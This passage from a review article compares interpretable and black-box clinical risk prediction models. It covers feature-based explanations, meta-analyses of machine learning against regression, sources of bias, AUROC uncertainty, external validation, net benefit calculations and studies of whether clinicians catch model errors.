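Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, obtained a closer reconstruction with a smaller transformer, trained on the diagnoses of 502,383 people in the UK Biobank. Their features preserved more than 99.7% of the variation in the internal state. To classify patients with treatment-resistant depression, they fitted a logistic regression to the reconstructed state and then rewrote it in terms of the features. If the reconstructed state is Dz + b, where z contains the features, and the regression gives it weights q, then the score is:

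q · (Dz + b) = (Dᵀq) · z + q · b

Each feature therefore has an exact coefficient, and the rewriting doesn't change any prediction. The AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.625 for hand-built summaries of the patient's history. The AUPRC was 0.124 with the features, 0.127 with the original internal state and 0.135 with a recurrent network, with overlapping confidence intervals. The models used each person's complete history, including diagnoses made after the treatment changes that defined the outcome, so these scores don't measure how well the models predict the outcome in advance.

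Naming the features took much more work than listing the events that activated them. One feature responded to acid reflux, but 99.6% of its activity came from people who also had gastritis or duodenitis at some point. The expected share among people with the same diagnoses was 31.2%, so the feature represented the combination. Another feature responded to 1 July, which made it look seasonal, but the database assigns that date to self-reported illnesses when the real date is missing. A language model drafted the descriptions, but Antal and colleagues didn't treat its confidence as proof that the descriptions were right. They tested selected features by editing records. Moving the diagnoses from 1 July to 15 June switched the date feature off completely. Of the features with enough data, 53% appeared in at least two of three training runs, though Antal and colleagues used a different matching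 method from Sainsbury and colleagues.

### Splitting the input into readable components

Kuschel and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and split its input into the same kind of components that they averaged for their linear model. The split must be reversible so that the components can be recombined into the original signal. The software gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 and searches for the smallest weights that keep the network's output within 0.01 of its original value. A component with a weight of 0 was unnecessary for that prediction.

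In one segment of the stepping exercise, average sweat level had a weight of 0.69, average heart rate 0.35 and heart-rate variability 0.13, while the temperature components had 0. The predictions still come from the original network, so the method loses no accuracy. Removal tests also supported the explanations. Removing the components marked as unimportant changed 0.2% of the classifications in the activity task and none in the seizure task, while removing the most important component changed 51.2% and 9.7%, respectively. Removing six components changed 38.2% of the seizure classifications, which suggests that the network relied on several signals at once.

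The explanation shows which components the network needed but not how it combined them. The component names can also mislead. For example, the "variability" component consists of the differences between successive heartbeat intervals, so a steady rise in heart rate counts as variability. The choice of components is also limited because it must be possible to rebuild the signal from them, and a single summary such as a slope or a maximum isn't enough to do that.

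The method can still help researchers find problems. Skin temperature had some importance for detecting seizures, although it isn't an established sign of one. Kuschel and colleagues suspect a flaw in the data, possibly caused by blankets sometimes covering the patients' wrists. They tested the method only on continuous wristband signals. It is less clear what the components should be in a hospital record with three creatinine results and one lactate.

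## How far can the comparisons be trusted, and does a small gap matter to patients?

Many studies of clinical risk models are too small to show whether a simple model is less accurate than a black box. Systematic reviews reduce the effect of chance by pooling many studies, but they don't reduce the effect of design faults that the studies share.

### What the reviews found

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors. The most common machine-learning methods were decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines.

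The team rated a comparison as low risk of bias only if the researchers had validated both models properly, given them the same predictors, and used the same methods for both to handle continuous variables, select variables and correct for rare outcomes. The team measured differences in ln(AUROC ÷ (1 − AUROC)) because AUROC can't go above 1.

In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning scored 0.34 higher than logistic regression on this scale, enough to raise an AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85. In the 145 at low risk, the average difference was 0.00 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.18). If logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.80, that interval corresponds to 0.77 to 0.83 for machine learning. The review is therefore good evidence against a large average advantage, but it can't exclude an AUROC gap of 0.02, which is typical of the intensive care studies. The average also includes single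 decision trees, which did worse than the other algorithms, so the more opaque methods may have averaged slightly above 0.00.

This result compares learning algorithms, not temporal features. A study of readable summaries against raw sequences would count as having a high risk of bias, however carefully it was run, because a low-risk comparison needs identical predictors. The review also excluded new methods, predictions from individual signals and high-dimensional data.

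Some later reviews also found little difference. *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* (2026) gives a pooled AUROC of 0.75 for machine learning and 0.76 for other models, mostly logistic regression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression averaged 0.83 and machine learning 0.81, but the machine-learning scores varied more, from 0.65 to 0.98, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for regression.

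Three other reviews favour machine learning, though each result has a weakness:

- For five-year breast cancer survival, *Evaluating the Performance of Machine Learning Models for Predicting 5-Year Breast Cancer* (2026) gives 0.84 for XGBoost and 0.79 for logistic regression. The intervals overlap, and results varied so much between studies that the averages are hard to compare.
- For leaks after stomach cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) gives 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression, but only two of the six studies used machine learning.
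- For death after a procedure to open the heart's arteries, *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* (2025) gives 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for established scores. Researchers had developed those scores on other patients, so part of the gap may come from fitting a model to newer data. A new regression could have the same benefit.

Reviews of cancer survival prediction, where the traditional method is Cox regression, differ more clearly in their findings. *Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction* (Huang, Bazzazzadehgan and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven studies and found a standardised difference of 0.01 in favour of machine learning, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (2025) reviewed 196 studies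 and found better results for machine learning in nearly all cancer types. But 70 of those studies used genetic or protein data, 40 used measurements from scans, and 11 reported only how well the model fitted its training data.

The type of data may explain much of the disagreement. In *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl compared Cox regression with random survival forests and a neural network on six clinical datasets. Machine learning did better on imaging and high-dimensional data but gained very little on ordinary clinical tables. They also gave the machine-learning model Cox regression's prediction as an extra input, so any improvement would show what Cox regression had missed. In some datasets, penalizing large coefficients in Cox regression recovered much of machine learning's advantage.

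### Few reviews test temporal features

None of these pooled results separates models with temporal features from those without. According to *Harnessing repeated measurements of predictor variables for clinical risk prediction*, most clinical prediction models use information from a single time point, so the pooled evidence probably mostly concerns static predictors. That review also cites some evidence that repeated measurements improve accuracy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that no method is best for every dataset, but list data rich in temporal detail among the cases where machine learning has an advantage.

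Two reviews focus on patient records over time. Morid and colleagues reviewed 77 studies that used deep learning on time series. They argue that traditional models can't use sequence adequately because they depend on coarse summaries such as means and standard deviations. This criticism is fair for means but doesn't apply to slopes, durations or ordered patterns. Hama reviewed 84 studies in *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (2025) and found that models trained on more patients tended to have higher AUROCs. This fits the theory that complex models need more data, though the studies also predicted different outcomes. Neither review gives a pooled estimate of the accuracy gap between deep learning and interpretable temporal features.

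Markus and colleagues found some trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in the Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) network, whose members around the world convert health records to a common format. The size of the trade-off varied between prediction tasks, so even a correct average gap is a poor guide to any particular task.

### Faults that widen or narrow the gap

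A weak baseline makes the black box look better. Only 7 of the 71 studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review examined whether their logistic regression should include curved relationships instead of straight lines, and 63 didn't mention interactions between predictors. Most machine-learning methods detect both automatically. The same problem affects simulations, where researchers set the true relationships themselves. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning* covers ten studies of the time until an event. Some simulated curved relationships or effects that changed over time, but none of these included the terms needed to represent them in Cox regression. These simulations therefore don't show how well a correctly specified Cox model would have performed.

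Giving the models unequal information has a similar effect. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* found that 3 of 12 studies gave the machine-learning model and the logistic regression different predictors. In temporal studies, the black-box model often receives the whole sequence while the interpretable model receives only the latest values, as in the COVID-19 benchmark.

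Poor tuning usually favours the simpler model. A network has many settings, such as its number of layers and learning rate, and can do badly if researchers leave them at their defaults. For the most common algorithms in Christodoulou and colleagues' review, at least half the studies didn't report clearly how researchers chose the settings.

Leakage of test data into model development can favour either type of model. In 48 of the 71 studies, the validation was unclear or potentially biased, often because researchers had tuned settings or selected variables using all the data. Tuning settings on test patients tends to favour black boxes, which have more settings to adjust. Choosing patterns on test patients, as may have happened in the burn study, favours pattern-based models.

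Time windows can also include information from too late in the illness. A common design works backwards from the outcome, using the last 24 hours before death for patients who died and the last 24 before discharge for survivors. Clinicians can't know when those 24 hours begin. Pungitore and Subbian cite a case study of hospital deaths and low potassium in which this design gave misleading results. The design would inflate scores for both interpretable and black-box models, and more so for whichever is better at detecting a final decline.

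Researchers who propose a method also have a reason to tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Morid and colleagues recorded the baselines in each deep-learning study to identify models that were "outperformed by the proposed model", which suggests that proposed models rarely do worse than their baselines in this literature. Papers that introduce a readable method can be biased in its favor for the same reason. Christodoulou and colleagues avoided much of this bias by excluding papers that introduced a new method.

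Comparing models on data from one hospital can favour the model that best learns that hospital's care practices. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) points out that a model may detect the care that follows a suspected disease instead of the disease itself. A flexible model can learn more of these practices, but interpretable features such as lactate orders also depend on them.

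Faults of this kind are still common. In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026), 64 studies had a high risk of bias in model development. *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction Models for Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) gives the same rating to 24 studies, 13 of them partly because their samples were too small. A high risk of bias means a score is unreliable, but it doesn't show which kind of model the bias favours.

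### How much can chance explain?

Even a faultless study can't measure a small gap if its test set contains few events. Let A be the AUROC, n₁ the number of test patients with the event and n₀ the number without it. A standard formula for the variance of the AUROC is:

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁n₀)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 100 deaths among 1,000 test patients, the variance is:

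(0.16 + 99 × 0.027 + 899 × 0.071) ÷ 90,000 ≈ 0.00074

The standard error is the square root, or 0.027, so the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 0.053, or about 0.75 to 0.85. More survivors would barely narrow it, because the 100 deaths account for nearly all of the uncertainty.

The gap between two models can be estimated more precisely when both are tested on the same patients, because patients whose outcomes are hard for one model to predict are usually hard for the other. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.027 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the standard error of the gap is 0.027 × √(2 × 0.2), or 0.017. An observed gap of 0.02 then has a confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.05. The test set would need roughly 285 deaths for that interval to exclude zero, and many of the studies with gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 had fewer deaths than that.

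### Do readable models hold up better elsewhere?

An interpretable model that is slightly less accurate than a black-box model at the hospital where it was trained could still be the better choice at another hospital, but few studies test this. Only 7 of the 84 studies in Hama's review examined whether their models generalised, and about a fifth of the 196 cancer survival studies used external data.

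John, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest tests in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost and two deep networks (a ResNet and a transformer) to predict dementia, lung cancer and a change of diagnosis from depression to bipolar disorder. They trained the models on six databases and tested them on eleven from North America, Europe and Asia.

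On new patients from the training database, the four methods did not differ significantly in AUROC. On other databases, logistic regression and XGBoost did significantly better than the networks. This advantage came from models trained on the four smaller databases. When John and colleagues trained and tested models on the two largest, which had up to 7.8 million patients per task, the methods performed equally well.

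These results suggest that having enough data mattered more than interpretability, because XGBoost, a black box, transferred as well as logistic regression. The statistical test compared ranks, so it can't show how large the advantage was. Some individual scores were also very uncertain. One transformer scored 0.88 for lung cancer at a New York hospital, but with only 21 cases, the interval ran from 0.68 to 1.00.

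The study didn't test temporal features either. Its inputs were age, sex, a score for other illnesses, and yes-or-no values for diagnoses and prescriptions in the previous year. John and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer can use the order of events, which they removed, so the networks might have done better with the full record.

Changes in records over time can reduce a model's accuracy as much as a change of hospital. In 2019, Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on older MIMIC records and tested them on later ones. After the hospital replaced its record system in 2008, the AUROC of a random forest for predicting death fell by 0.29. When the researchers first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts defined by experts, it fell by only 0.06. The random forest was a black box in both cases, so this is evidence that readable inputs can make a model more robust. One likely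 reason is that "heart rate" keeps its meaning when a new system changes the code for it.

A model with readable inputs can still lose accuracy in new patient groups. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes an XGBoost model for liver scarring that used ordinary clinical variables. Its AUROC was 0.816 on British test data but 0.746 and 0.793 in two other groups. The disease was also defined differently in those groups, which may explain part of the drop.

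### What a small gap means for decisions

AUROC doesn't show how many patients a model would help. Net benefit comes closer, because it counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p)

N is the number of patients, and p is the risk threshold at which staff act. If they act at a risk of 10%, the weight is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. Only 1 of the 71 studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review and 6 of the 196 cancer survival studies used a decision curve.

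Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and staff act at a risk of 10%. A readable model has an AUROC of 0.80 and a black box 0.82. If both are well calibrated and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, the results are:

| | Readable model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 72 | 74 |
| Missed patients | 28 | 26 |
| False positives | 248 | 233 |
| Net benefit | 0.044 | 0.048 |

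The readable model's net benefit is 72/1,000 − (248/1,000 × 1/9) = 0.044, about 0.004 lower than the black box's. This difference is equivalent to the black box finding four more patients per 1,000 without any extra false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, as does treating everyone in this example, because 100/1,000 − (900/1,000 × 1/9) = 0. The readable model therefore provides about 92% of the black box's benefit.

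The remaining 8% can still matter. If a health system used the models on a million such patients a year, the black box would flag about 2,000 more of those who deteriorate. If early treatment saved one in twenty of them, about 100 more patients would die each year with the readable model. This is the best argument against accepting even a small loss of accuracy, but it holds only if the gap is real, the gap persists at other hospitals and staff act on the alerts.

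Poor calibration could cancel the black box's advantage. Suppose the black box predicts twice the true odds for every patient, so that a true risk of 10% appears as 18%. Its AUROC stays at 0.82, but staff now act on many patients whose true risk is below 10%. It flags 88 of the patients who deteriorate and 410 who don't, for a net benefit of 0.042, slightly below the readable model's 0.044. Recalibration would fix this, but someone would first have to check the calibration, and nobody had done so in 56 of the 71 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed.

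### Do clinicians catch more errors with a readable model?

Supporters of readable models argue that clinicians can correct some of the models' mistakes. In the example above, clinicians would match the black box by finding 2 of the 28 patients the readable model missed and dismissing 15 of its 248 false alarms. That seems achievable, but clinicians can also correct a black box when its output conflicts with what they see, so the benefit of readability is only the extra corrections it makes possible. Clinicians could also wrongly dismiss correct alerts, and dismissing 2 of the 72 would cancel the gain from finding 2 missed patients.

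Experiments have so far given this argument little support. In a 2023 randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions, and by 4.4 points when they also saw explanations. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations highlighted parts of chest X-rays after the model had made its prediction, so the study is weak evidence about models that are readable by design.

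In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested interpretable models with members of the public who were estimating apartment prices. People who saw a simple model's coefficients were better at predicting its output if it used few features. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information distracted them. Doctors might do better, since they know far more about patients than most people know about apartment prices. Still, Markus and colleagues warn that explanations can reduce the combined performance of a person and a model.

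The clinical studies of AI tools described earlier didn't compare a readable tool with an opaque one, so they don't settle the question. The benefit of catching errors is therefore less well established than the small loss of accuracy it is supposed to offset.
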